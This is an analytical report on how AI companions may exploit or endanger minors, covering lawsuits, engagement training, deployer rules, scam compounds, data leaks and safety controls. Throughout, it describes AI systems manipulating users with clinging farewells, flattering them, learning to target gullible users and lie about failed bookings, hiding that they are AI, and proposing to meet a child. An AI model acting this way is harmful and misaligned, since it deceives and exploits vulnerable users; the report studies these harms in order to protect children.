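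In the Character.AI test, an adult character suggested to a supposed 14-year-old that they earn money together from a sexual livestream. The suggestion was part of the story, and the character did not ask the user to turn on a camera. Real sextortion offenders also demand sexual activity online, but the character had no way to obtain it. The researchers report no request for a real picture in their 50 hours of conversation. Because many of those conversations became romantic, this is modest evidence that Character.AI's characters seldom asked for real pictures.

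The lawsuits make some claims that go further than the test findings, but these remain allegations. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024, alleged that a Character.AI chatbot initiated abusive and sexual interactions with him. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that Character.AI and Google settled her case in January 2026, so it ended without a trial. In a suit filed in December 2026, another mother alleges that a PolyBuzz character engaged her nine-year-old in sexual chat. *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (Barmann, 2026) mentions no request for photographs.

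West Virginia's case against Snap involves a different request, to meet in person. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026), the complaint cites tests in which My AI, Snap's general chatbot, claimed to be a 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a user who had said they were 13. The chatbot could not have turned up, but a child who believed it might have gone to the meeting place, or might have been more willing to accept a similar invitation from a person later.

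No one has therefore observed an AI companion asking a minor for sexual photographs, though the possibility is still something to fear. The lack of cases is only weakly reassuring, because a child who had sent a picture would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and R's parents found her chats only by searching her phone. If a companion did obtain such a picture, it would be stored in the deployer's records with the rest of the conversation, and the danger to the child would depend on who could access it.

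## What changes when there is no human perpetrator?

Every romance scam has a person behind it who wants something. An ordinary AI companion involves a model that writes the replies, a deployer that sets the rules and prices, and often a user who wrote the character. One of them may have something like a scammer's intent, or none of them may, and the pressure on a young user may have some other source.

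### What a scammer's intent does

Scammers choose victims by looking for signs of low self-esteem or emotional vulnerability in what people reveal online, according to the earlier research that Amirkhani and colleagues review, most of which is about adults. They also fit the lie to the victim. Hiva wanted a husband, so the man pretended he wanted to marry her. And they decide when to ask for more, as Mahi's scammer did when he began by asking for a picture of her without her hijab.

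A scammer can also stop. Amirkhani and colleagues write that several scammers ended the relationship themselves and presented their confessions as lessons in online safety, although Maria's is the only confession they quote. Mahi's sister threatened the man with legal action, which can only work on someone with something to lose.

All of this comes from victims, since nobody interviewed the scammers, and some of the apparent planning may have been luck. If a man promises marriage to fifty girls and keeps writing to the three who answer, his victims will be girls who find the promise appealing, even if he understood none of them. Training can similarly fit a chatbot's replies to its users by trying many replies and keeping the ones that work.

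### How engagement training could produce a clinging goodbye

Engagement training means adjusting a model to produce replies that keep users chatting or bring them back. Suppose 1,000 users of a companion app say goodbye, and the model answers 900 of them with "Sleep well!" and the other 100 with "Wait, there's something I wanted to tell you." Nobody asked the model for the second reply. It learned from human writing, in which people sometimes try to stop each other from leaving.

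The app records who sends another message within ten minutes. Of the users who got the polite reply, 5% (45 people) do, compared with 30% (30 people) of those who got the clinging reply. A separate program, called a reward model, learns from these records to predict how likely a reply is to keep a user chatting. It gives the clinging reply a higher score.

The company now has the chatbot draft four replies to every goodbye and sends the one with the highest score. It sends the polite line only if all four drafts are polite, which happens 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the clinging line reaches 34% of users instead of 10%. The company then retrains the chatbot on the replies it sent, which raises the share of clinging drafts to 34%. It again sends the highest-scoring of four drafts.

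| Stage | Users who get the clinging line | Users out of 1,000 who keep chatting |
|---|---|---|
| Before any selection | 10% | 75 |
| Best of four drafts | 34% | 136 |
| After one retraining | 81% | 254 |
| After two retrainings | 99.9% | 300 |

The example assumes that the reward model is always right and that retraining copies the chosen replies perfectly, so a real change would be slower and messier. But nobody in the example decides to make the companion clingy. An engineer who looks only at the last column sees that four times as many people keep chatting.

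The records also don't show why people wrote back. A reply like "No, I really have to sleep" counts as a success. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, many of the adults who kept writing were repeating that they had to go.

### Engagement training in real products

The toy example simplifies a method that Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described for the companion app Chai. Their chatbot drafted four replies, and a reward model trained on records of users' conversations picked one. They did not retrain the chatbot itself. In a 30-day test on new users, they compared reward models that predicted different things:

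| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. The replies that best kept people talking differed from those that best brought them back. Whether a company prefers longer conversations or more return visits probably depends on how it charges.

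Irvine and colleagues measured how long people chatted and whether they returned, but not whether the chosen replies were more manipulative. When De Freitas and colleagues tested farewells two years later, Chai had the lowest share of manipulative ones among the five apps that produced any. Chai may have changed its methods by then. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute manipulative farewells to engagement training alone. A model can also learn them from human writing or produce them when it is told to play a possessive character.

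Meta went further and trained 15 successive versions of a model for the characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). The stated goal was engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. To help select training examples, Meta also predicted whether a real user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

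Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in the number of people who used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them. These figures don't separate minors from adults.

One version failed because its training had pushed too hard towards whatever the reward model scored highly. Its replies filled up with emojis, and use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team then limited how far training could push later versions. The fall in engagement gave them a clear warning, which they would not have had if the replies had become clinging and raised engagement. The main measures that Nie and colleagues list for replies include length, emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, but not guilt or pressure to stay. They also describe safety filters and reviews, and nothing in the paper shows that Meta's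 characters became manipulative.

### Training that singles out vulnerable users

The toy chatbot is clingy with every user, whereas a scammer picks people who are likely to give in. Simulations suggest that training can also lead a chatbot to target such people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit they wanted to continue, such as drug use, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them.

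Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could identify them from descriptions of their character, such as being gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the researchers removed the hint about gullibility. The model learned to treat these users differently because doing so earned the most approval overall, even though nobody had told it to look for easy targets.

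Filtering the training data helped only partly. In another setting, a chatbot whose ticket-booking tool failed learned to lie that the booking had worked. When the researchers filtered out training conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of making the trip. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly did not detect the changes in the models.

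Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead of real people, and wrote them to reward bad behaviour in conversations of one or two exchanges. They argue that a small minority of such users would be enough for a model to learn the behaviour, and some lonely teenagers would plausibly approve of replies that are bad for them. But no one has shown that a commercial companion has learned to pick out lonely teenagers.

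El and Zou (2025) later found a similar trade-off in *Moloch's Bargain*, which trained models to compete for an audience in simulations of advertising, elections and social media. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, although they had told the models to stay truthful. The models were writing for an audience rather than talking to one attached user, so the result supports the general mechanism more than any claim about companions.

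### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

The best-documented case with real users involves a general assistant. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

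OpenAI hadn't planned for the model to flatter users, but it was warned about the model's behavior before release. Some of its expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep the conversation going. In trials, however, users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily, and OpenAI released it.

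OpenAI then changed the standing instructions within days and restored an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Maria's scammer released one girl when he changed his mind, whereas a deployer can change what hundreds of millions of people receive. But a deployer may fix only part of the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, which included the version the company had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version to avoid losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

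The case involved ChatGPT's users in general, not minors in particular. It also shows that "nobody planned it" may soon stop being a full explanation. Once the tone team had raised its concerns, people at OpenAI were choosing between those concerns and daily use figures.

### Could the model itself have intent?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines intent in a way that can apply to software. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The definition makes no claim about machine minds and is meant to separate systematic manipulation from a manipulative reply that occurs by chance.

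They also describe a more concrete definition of intent by Hal Ashton, inspired by criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The toy app arguably meets all four conditions. It drafts four replies, so it could have sent a different one. Its reward model predicts that the clinging line will keep the user chatting, the next message shows whether it did, and the company scores the system on whether the user keeps chatting.

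But the prediction comes from the reward model, and the chatbot that writes the line predicts only text. After retraining, the company could switch the reward model off and the chatbot would keep writing clingy replies, so users would get the same words from a system that meets fewer of Ashton's conditions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects intention with an agent's reasons for acting. For the toy chatbot, keeping the user may only be why the reply survived training, not the chatbot's own reason for writing it.

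Carroll and colleagues also discuss a test for intent based on whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If users began to leave faster after clinging replies, the toy chatbot would keep sending those replies until someone retrained it, while the company would notice the change in its figures and adjust. By this test, the best candidate for having intent is the whole process of training and release, which includes people.

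A sceptic would say that a text generator wants nothing. It writes "I'll miss you" because those words fit the conversation, and it loses nothing when the user leaves. On this view, it could harm the most vulnerable users most without preferring them as targets. The functional definitions don't refute this, because they don't address whether the system has a mind.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't settle whether it acts with intent. Williams and colleagues point out that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. They had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning often showed a willingness to deceive users, supposedly for their own good, and in rare cases gave openly harmful motives.

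Manipulation can also be defined without settling any of this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses the term for an AI system that covertly steers a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition is more useful for a comparison with scams, because Amin would have been just as afraid of losing his girlfriend if a program had written her messages. The sceptic is still right that there is nobody inside the model to blame, frighten or persuade.

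### The person who wrote the character

A user who describes a character as jealous presumably wants it to be jealous, and training has made models better at carrying out such wishes. In tests by Nie and colleagues, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in an early version to 5.8% in the first public release. This helps a user who wrote a patient study partner, but it also makes a possessive character more likely to stay possessive.

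Still, someone who writes a mafia boss character has little in common with Mahi's scammer. The writer doesn't choose who talks to the character and usually gains nothing if a 14-year-old stays up late talking to it. Many writers probably just want a good story, and some may be teenagers themselves. Nothing suggests that whoever created the Character.AI character that threatened suicide wanted to frighten anyone.

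A character's author can be careless, for instance by publishing a violent boyfriend character with a description that appeals to children. But the platform decides whether to accept the character and whom to show it to. An author who builds a character to get money or pictures from minors is a different case, because that author is a human perpetrator.

### What deployers have written down

A deployer's instructions and rules are the closest thing to a record of its intentions, but outsiders rarely see them. Two sets from 2025 became well known, though the evidence for one is stronger than for the other.

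Ani is an animated girlfriend that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its Grok chatbot in July 2025. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* traces her supposed instructions to an X user called @techdevnotes, who posted them on 14 July, the day Musk announced the feature. They describe Ani as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend". TechDevNotes' *Grok Companion Ani*, on a website that shares the account's name, adds that she can be extremely jealous and possessive and that the relationship is "codependent". MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes similar wording, including instructions to start sexual content, and attributes it to xAI. It says xAI offered the companions to paying subscribers.

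Know Your Meme says only that the user claimed the text was Ani's instructions, so it is best treated as probably genuine but unconfirmed. Other leaks make it more believable. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok revealed instructions for xAI's characters, including a conspiracy theorist. Social Media Today quotes a version that tells this character to "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." The stated purpose of the questions is engagement, although asking questions is also part of ordinary good conversation.

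If the Ani text is genuine, xAI asked for her jealousy, and engagement training isn't needed to explain it. The company would then have scripted for every user the kind of pressure that Amin's scammer applied to one boy. That still falls short of a scammer's intent. A company may want a jealous character because customers enjoy one, and the instructions in these reports don't mention minors or tell Ani to stop anyone from leaving.

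The evidence about Meta is much stronger, because it comes from a document that Meta confirmed was real. Jeff Horwitz's investigation for Reuters, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), made the document public. "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", as quoted in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

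According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. It also stated that the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable replies. Horwitz reports that Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta that the company revised the rules only when the report made them public. Reuters places the change slightly earlier, but in both accounts Meta acted because of outside attention.

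A rule that permits romance with children does not instruct a chatbot to pursue it, and nothing in these reports shows that Meta wanted children to fall in love. But when a company trains a chatbot for engagement, the training will tend to favour flirtatious replies if they keep more 14-year-olds chatting and no rule marks them as unacceptable. Meta was training its characters for engagement until at least April 2025, four months before the Reuters report. No public evidence shows that this training made the characters flirt more with children, though the rules would have removed one obstacle to it.

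*Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) argues that when a system learns manipulative behaviour that nobody programmed, it is difficult to blame any individual designer, engineer or organisation. This is convincing for individual engineers but much less so for the organisation, which chose what to reward in training, can see the results and collects the income. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for safety however unpredictable their systems become.

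They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. This describes a careless deployer better than the image of a scammer does. The deployer aims for engagement and is reckless in not checking how the model gets it.

It is also becoming harder for companies to claim they didn't foresee the harm. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) calls attachment a predictable consequence of systems optimised for warmth, responsiveness and continued engagement. In 2020, after Replika users had become dependent on their companions, OpenAI staff debated whether Replika should be allowed to use their technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

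### What the law needs to prove

Suppose an AI companion falsely tells a 15-year-old that it will be deleted tonight unless she buys a subscription. If a man typed that message through a fake account, it would be fraud in most legal systems, because he knew it was false and wanted her money. If a trained model produced it and nobody at the company knew, no person lied to her. Courts do not treat software as capable of guilt, so a prosecutor would have to find a person with the state of mind that fraud requires.

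The same difficulty arises with the other offences in a romance scam. Extortion generally requires someone to make a threat in order to get something. Grooming offences typically involve an adult communicating with a child for a sexual purpose. A chatbot may produce every sentence a groomer would write, but it has no sexual purpose, and a deployer that failed to prevent the conversation will usually not have had one either.

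Under consumer protection law, the test is instead whether a business misled its customers or treated them unfairly. In many countries, a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company meant to do so. The false warning about deletion could be unlawful simply because it was likely to make people buy. Product liability, the law on harm from defective products, also often depends on the product and the injury rather than anyone's motives, although courts may disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a product.

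Speaking to Reuters about Meta's rules, Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. Because of that difference, Match's defence would be less help to a company whose own model wrote the false warning.

Intent can still matter because of how a law is worded. The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulative techniques used "purposefully", which might seem to exempt anything a model learned by itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a proposal, recommends applying the functional definition of intent to this word, so that it covers a systematic pattern of manipulation but not an accidental reply. On that reading, the toy chatbot's 34% would look much more purposeful than its original 10%.

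What people at the company knew also matters, even where the law does not require intent. If parents complain about the deletion message, and a manager looks into it, sees that it sells subscriptions and leaves it running, that manager knows the company is taking children's money through a false statement. Depending on the country and the offence, knowledge or recklessness may be enough for a criminal charge, and a company can sometimes be guilty through the people who run it. Proving such a case would require evidence such as internal warnings and approved rules, like those at OpenAI and Meta.

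Laws that don't require intent also have gaps. Consumer protection law works best when a customer has paid for something, and product liability has traditionally covered physical injury and damaged property more readily than distress. A minor who used a free AI companion and lost only sleep, study time and evenings with friends may find it hard to bring a claim under either.

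## What if a person uses a chatbot to exploit a minor?

In the invented case of Daniel, a man spent every evening for a month writing messages as "Mia". Suppose he had left the writing to a language model and stepped in only to ask for money and pictures. Daniel would still be the victim of a romance scam, and prosecutors would still have a person to charge. It is still uncertain how well software can do this work and whether criminals are already using it on minors.

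### Chatbots in scam compounds

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, a scam in which someone poses as a friend or lover and persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

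Low-level workers find the victims and befriend them over weeks or months, largely from scripts. Once a victim trusts them, the workers hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who takes the victim's money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the finding and befriending. The paper's summary presents this as the share of scam labour in general, but it comes from that division alone.

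From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. Nobody described a scam that ran without people. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, and the groups wanted their most skilled people to handle the final stage. Gressel and colleagues expect software to take over most of the befriending as prices fall, which seems likely.

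These groups have little interest in minors. Their workers ask early on about a person's job and investments and drop anyone without much money, which would exclude almost every 15-year-old. Chatbots could weaken that protection by reducing the work involved. Fifteen minutes a day for 60 days comes to 15 hours per teenager. If one in ten eventually paid (an invented rate), and the payment was $115, the average loss that people under 20 reported to the FBI for sextortion, the scammer would work 150 hours for $115, or about 77 cents an hour. If software did the writing, most of those hours would disappear, and such small sums might become worth pursuing. Scammers who want sexual material, as most of the Iranian ones did, never had this financial reason to leave teenagers alone.

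### A week of messages from two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win people's trust. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks. Of the 32 who began the study, 22 finished, all adults aged from 18 to over 65. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes each a day for seven days. Unknown to the participants, one partner was a person and the other was a language model posing as one. The chats were friendly rather than romantic. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

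In questionnaires at the end, participants reported trusting the model more than the human (p = 0.007). The model also persuaded 46% of the 22 participants to install an app, compared with 18% for the human. After learning that one partner was an AI model, one participant said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

The human chat partners in this experiment were people from the university who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work, not real scammers. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, so some participants may simply have preferred one app. Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, which gave it more chances to learn about them. The study is good evidence that a model can befriend adults at least as well as a briefly trained person can, but much weaker evidence that a model would beat a professional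 scammer. However, newer models have since surpassed the ones the researchers used, so a repeat of the experiment might find a larger gap.

The result provides little evidence about AI companions, because the participants thought they were talking to two people and none of them was using a product sold as AI. Someone who opens Replika knows it is an AI and may trust it less, or in a different way. The result also can't be applied to minors. A 14-year-old might trust a friendly stranger sooner than these adults did, or might recognise a chatbot's style sooner, and it would be unethical to run the same experiment on children to find out.

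The study is more relevant to scams like those in Iran, where the victims also believed that a made-up person was real. A model could probably have written most of what Nina's scammer sent her.

Automatic filters would probably not have detected this. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 simulated week-long conversations from the befriending stages of a scam. One tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations and the others 2% or less, but every flag was a mistake, so the true detection rate was zero. One tool, for example, classed a message containing the words "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. One of the same tools flagged nearly 98% of simulated tax scams, in which the scammer makes urgent threats.

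The simulated romances stopped before anyone asked for money, so the tools had little to detect, and the test can't show how they would handle a request for money. Asking the other person whether they are an AI is no protection either. In a separate test, models playing a human character never disclosed that they were AI when asked ordinary questions such as "Are you a bot?"

### Criminals who already target minors

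Figures on the use of chatbots against minors are poor. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts about 3,000 reports in 2025 in a catch-all category, "other forms of AI-facilitated exploitation, such as chat-based grooming or abuse". NCMEC does not say how many of these reports involved a chatbot that talked to a child. By comparison, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 1.4 million reports of online enticement, including more than 80,000 about sextortion.

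The 3,000 could be far too low. A messaging app receives only the finished message and usually can't tell whether the sender wrote it or copied it from a chatbot. Another 133,000 reports involved AI, but the company gave too little information to show how it was used. *Abuse at scale*, from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, warns that offenders can now automate grooming. That is technically plausible, given what a model achieved with adults in a week, but no published case seems to show software grooming a real minor from start to finish.

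A chatbot can also advise an offender without ever talking to the victim. In Texas, police arrested a 32-year-old volleyball coach whom they accuse of grooming a 16-year-old girl on his team for sex. CBS News' *Mesquite teacher and coach's arrest raises alarms about AI use* reports that police searched his device and found a plan for manipulating someone, which appeared to be AI-generated. These are allegations, and the article doesn't establish whether he followed the plan. He also knew the girl through their church and didn't need a false identity. If the police are right, the chatbot helped him plan, a skill scammers otherwise learn from friends, as Ayomide did, or from training in a compound.

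AI has changed the threats more visibly than the courtship. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender made a fake one to use as blackmail. An offender with a fake doesn't need the child's trust, as Mahi's scammer did, so the technology favours fast sextortion over the kind that begins with a long courtship. Girls who reported such fakes to the IWF, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, were terrified that their parents or friends would see them. Digitally altered material accounts for 21% of the reports that young people make through Report Remove, though not all of it involves AI (IWF, 2026). These pictures come from image generators, not companions, so they are a reason to worry about AI and sextortion but don't add to the case against companions.

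### Who else can read the chats?

A person who gets hold of what a minor has told an AI companion could threaten to tell the minor's parents and, unlike the companion, could carry out that threat.

Deployers are the first people in a position to use a chatbot to exploit a minor. Noé Campo can see the messages and photographs that people send on Seewa, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that the site has tagged about a third of the uploaded photographs as "intimate". Minh Luong, who built a platform called OpenCharacter, had also read many of its users' chats and found them disturbing. Most were romantic or sexual, and he thought the users were "on the younger side", though he collected no data on age. Nobody has accused either man of blackmail, and Campo said that he needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible. But a teenager on such a site doesn't know that a stranger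 has this access, and has to rely on that stranger not to misuse it.

The stranger can also change, as when Luong sold OpenCharacter to a buyer he did not name. Monitor's *Če balon UI poči, grozi največje razkritje osebnih podatkov v zgodovini* points out that a bankrupt company can sell its user data, so Character.AI's chats may change hands too. *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that adults' chat histories will go to the new owner if the court approves the sale. Those "adults" could include minors who gave a false date of birth, unless the company has found them. A corporate buyer has little reason to blackmail anyone. The more likely danger is a leak, since each new owner adds employees, contractors and computer systems that could expose the chats.

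### Leaked chats and blackmail

Extortion has followed at least one breach of a companion service. In September 2024, hackers took data from Muah.AI, a site that sells uncensored AI girlfriends. Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their details have leaked, lists 1.9 million email addresses in its entry *Muah.AI Data Breach*. The addresses were stored with users' requests for AI images. Many of the requests were sexual, and many described the exploitation of children.

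Within weeks of the breach, criminals were reported to be using the data for extortion. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) notes that it was unclear whether they had read what their targets wrote or only had the addresses. Linklaters' *The muah.ai data breach*, a law firm's analysis, mentions reports that some blackmailers contacted IT workers and demanded access to their employers' systems instead of money. These reports concern adults with jobs, some of whom could go to prison for what they had typed. A 14-year-old who flirted with a fictional character has much less to hide, but may not feel that way.

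Later leaks exposed similar material, apparently without any reported extortion. In August 2025 researchers found that two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left millions of messages from more than 400,000 users unprotected. The data included links to users' personal photographs, according to Teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images*. Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* (2026) records that someone published data from Cuties AI, including 144,000 email addresses, on a hacking forum. After a breach at My Lovely AI in April 2026, a hacker claimed to be auctioning the stolen database, which BeyondMachines' *MyLovely.AI Data Breach Exposes Intimate Content and Personal Data of Users* describes as a sextortion risk. These accounts don't give users' ages, so the number of minors affected is unclear.

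Two other leaks clearly or probably involved minors, but neither product was a companion app. Bondu sells a talking plush toy for children. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reports that anyone with a Gmail account could read about 50,000 of the toy's chats. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* adds that names, birth dates and family details were visible. Bondu closed the security gap quickly and said it had found no sign that anyone except the researchers who discovered it had used it. The other product, FlirtAI, gives dating advice on screenshots of people's conversations, and its users appear to be mostly teenagers. TechRadar's *AI ‘wingman’ app leaks 160,000 screenshots of private chats* reports that the app exposed 160,000 of these screenshots. They also contain the other person's messages,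 so the leak could expose the private messages of a girl who had never heard of the app.

General chatbots may hold more of what minors confide, because far more minors use them. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that Chat & Ask AI, an app that claims over 50 million users, exposed hundreds of millions of messages, including questions about suicide.

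Blackmailers can work with as little as an email address. Malwarebytes' *Sextortion scammers are exploiting ShinyHunters data leaks* describes criminals who took addresses from unrelated breaches, including one at the textbook publisher McGraw Hill, and demanded $2,000 from each recipient, claiming to have infected their devices. A person who has done nothing embarrassing can ignore such an email fairly easily, but it would be much harder to ignore if it quoted something private they had really written to an AI companion.

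No public case seems to show a criminal using companion chats to blackmail a minor. The criminal would need to connect a chat to a real child and find someone the child was afraid of. Some chats could reveal both, because some teenagers tell companions their real names and secrets. Text is weaker blackmail material than a photograph, since a teenager can say it was only a story. But R, who had sent no pictures, was still terrified that her mother had looked at her chats.

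Once someone has copied the data, the deployer can't delete those copies, so what a 14-year-old confides this year could still be used against them at 24.

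## What can a deployer control, and do the controls work?

A dating site or social network that wants to stop romance scams has to police strangers. In the Online Fraud Charter, a voluntary 2023 agreement with the British government, large technology companies promised to remove fraudulent content and to let people on dating services prove who they are. An identity check might have protected Daniel, because the man behind "Mia" could not have proved that he was a 16-year-old girl. But the man wrote the messages himself, so the platform could only try to catch him.

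An AI companion's messages come from the deployer's own system, not from a stranger the deployer has to catch. If the deployer doesn't want a character to beg a 15-year-old to stay up, it can change the character. That is far more control than any platform has over a scammer, though the deployer can't fully predict what a language model will write.

### What each setting could stop

| Setting | What a deployer could do for minors | What this could weaken | What it would miss |
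|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stop rewarding replies just because users keep chatting | Clinging farewells | Pleading that the model learned from human writing |
| Standing instructions | Forbid romance, jealousy and talk of secrecy | Courtship and isolation from parents | Replies that break the instructions |
| Filters | Block sexual content and threats | Coercive scenes | Attachment that grows through harmless messages |
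| Memory | Forget personal details between chats | The sense of a shared past | Attachment within one long chat |
| Notifications | Send none | Pressure to come back | Users who come back anyway |
| Prices | Sell no extra messages, gems or random draws | Payments made out of attachment | Loss of time and privacy |
| Age assurance | Find out which users are minors | Nothing directly, but the other settings depend on it | Minors who pass as adults |
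| Logs | Encrypt chats and delete them early | Blackmail by outsiders | Copies that someone has already made |

Some of these settings are software switches. If a deployer turns off notifications for minors, no character can message a girl on holiday to ask why she is with another man. Training and instructions only make a particular reply more or less likely. Meta's characters still occasionally departed from their written personalities even after extensive training, so a rule against expressing jealousy would presumably fail sometimes too.

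Filters can miss the early stages of grooming because the messages are friendly. The moderation tools that Gressel and colleagues tested missed every simulated romance scam. Filters are better suited to catching what comes later, when a character makes a threat or starts a sexual scene.

The settings can also involve trade-offs. Deleting chats early protects teenagers from blackmail, but it also destroys the evidence if a character has harmed them. Turning off memory removes something that could be used to manipulate them, but that they also value.

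### Safety features in 30 companion apps

In December 2025, Brigham and colleagues tested 30 of the 489 companion apps they had found. They chose the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top 10% by number of reviews, and ten from the remaining 90%. One researcher went through each app using an adult's date of birth and a fixed script of nine messages. The results therefore show what safeguards the apps offered, but not how they would have treated a child.

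Twenty-four of the 30 apps had an adult rating in the app stores, and five of those never asked for the user's age. Most of the others relied on what the user told them, such as a date of birth. An adult rating may alert a parent who looks at the app store, but it does little to stop a 13-year-old with their own phone.

Only four apps had parental controls, all among the ten most reviewed. Talkie Lab's "Teenager Mode" turned off image generation and stopped users from searching for, creating or sharing characters. Character.AI could email parents weekly statistics about their child's activity, but not the content of the chats. Grok had a mode for children, but a separate risk assessment cited by Brigham and colleagues found that it still produced sexual and violent content after prolonged use.

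Fourteen apps displayed a notice that the content came from AI. Nine of them put it at the top of the chat, where new messages soon pushed it out of view, and only two apps kept a notice visible throughout. A permanent label would mainly help a child who is unsure whether they are talking to an AI.

None of the apps responded with a support message of its own when the researcher wrote "im depressed". The script did not mention suicide or self-harm, for ethical reasons, so the apps may have had crisis measures that it didn't trigger. Seven apps' terms of service referred users in a crisis to suitable help, but a distressed teenager is unlikely to read those terms.

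The apps did no better at limiting what a leak could expose. The researchers found privacy policies for 27 apps, and 19 of those policies stated that the app collected users' conversations. Three apps reported in Google's store that they didn't encrypt data sent to the company, and five gave users no way to request deletion. Tolan described its companions as friends, but its terms told users not to enter personal data. Linky gave users in-app currency for uploading photographs and for sharing details such as their height, weight and occupation. The study doesn't suggest that Linky wanted sexual pictures, but an app that rewards users for uploading photographs is unlikely to teach a child to be careful about sending them.

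### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

A deployer's most sweeping control is to bar minors altogether. Character.AI announced in late October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within four weeks and limit it to two hours a day until then. Minors could still use characters for narrower activities, such as making videos.

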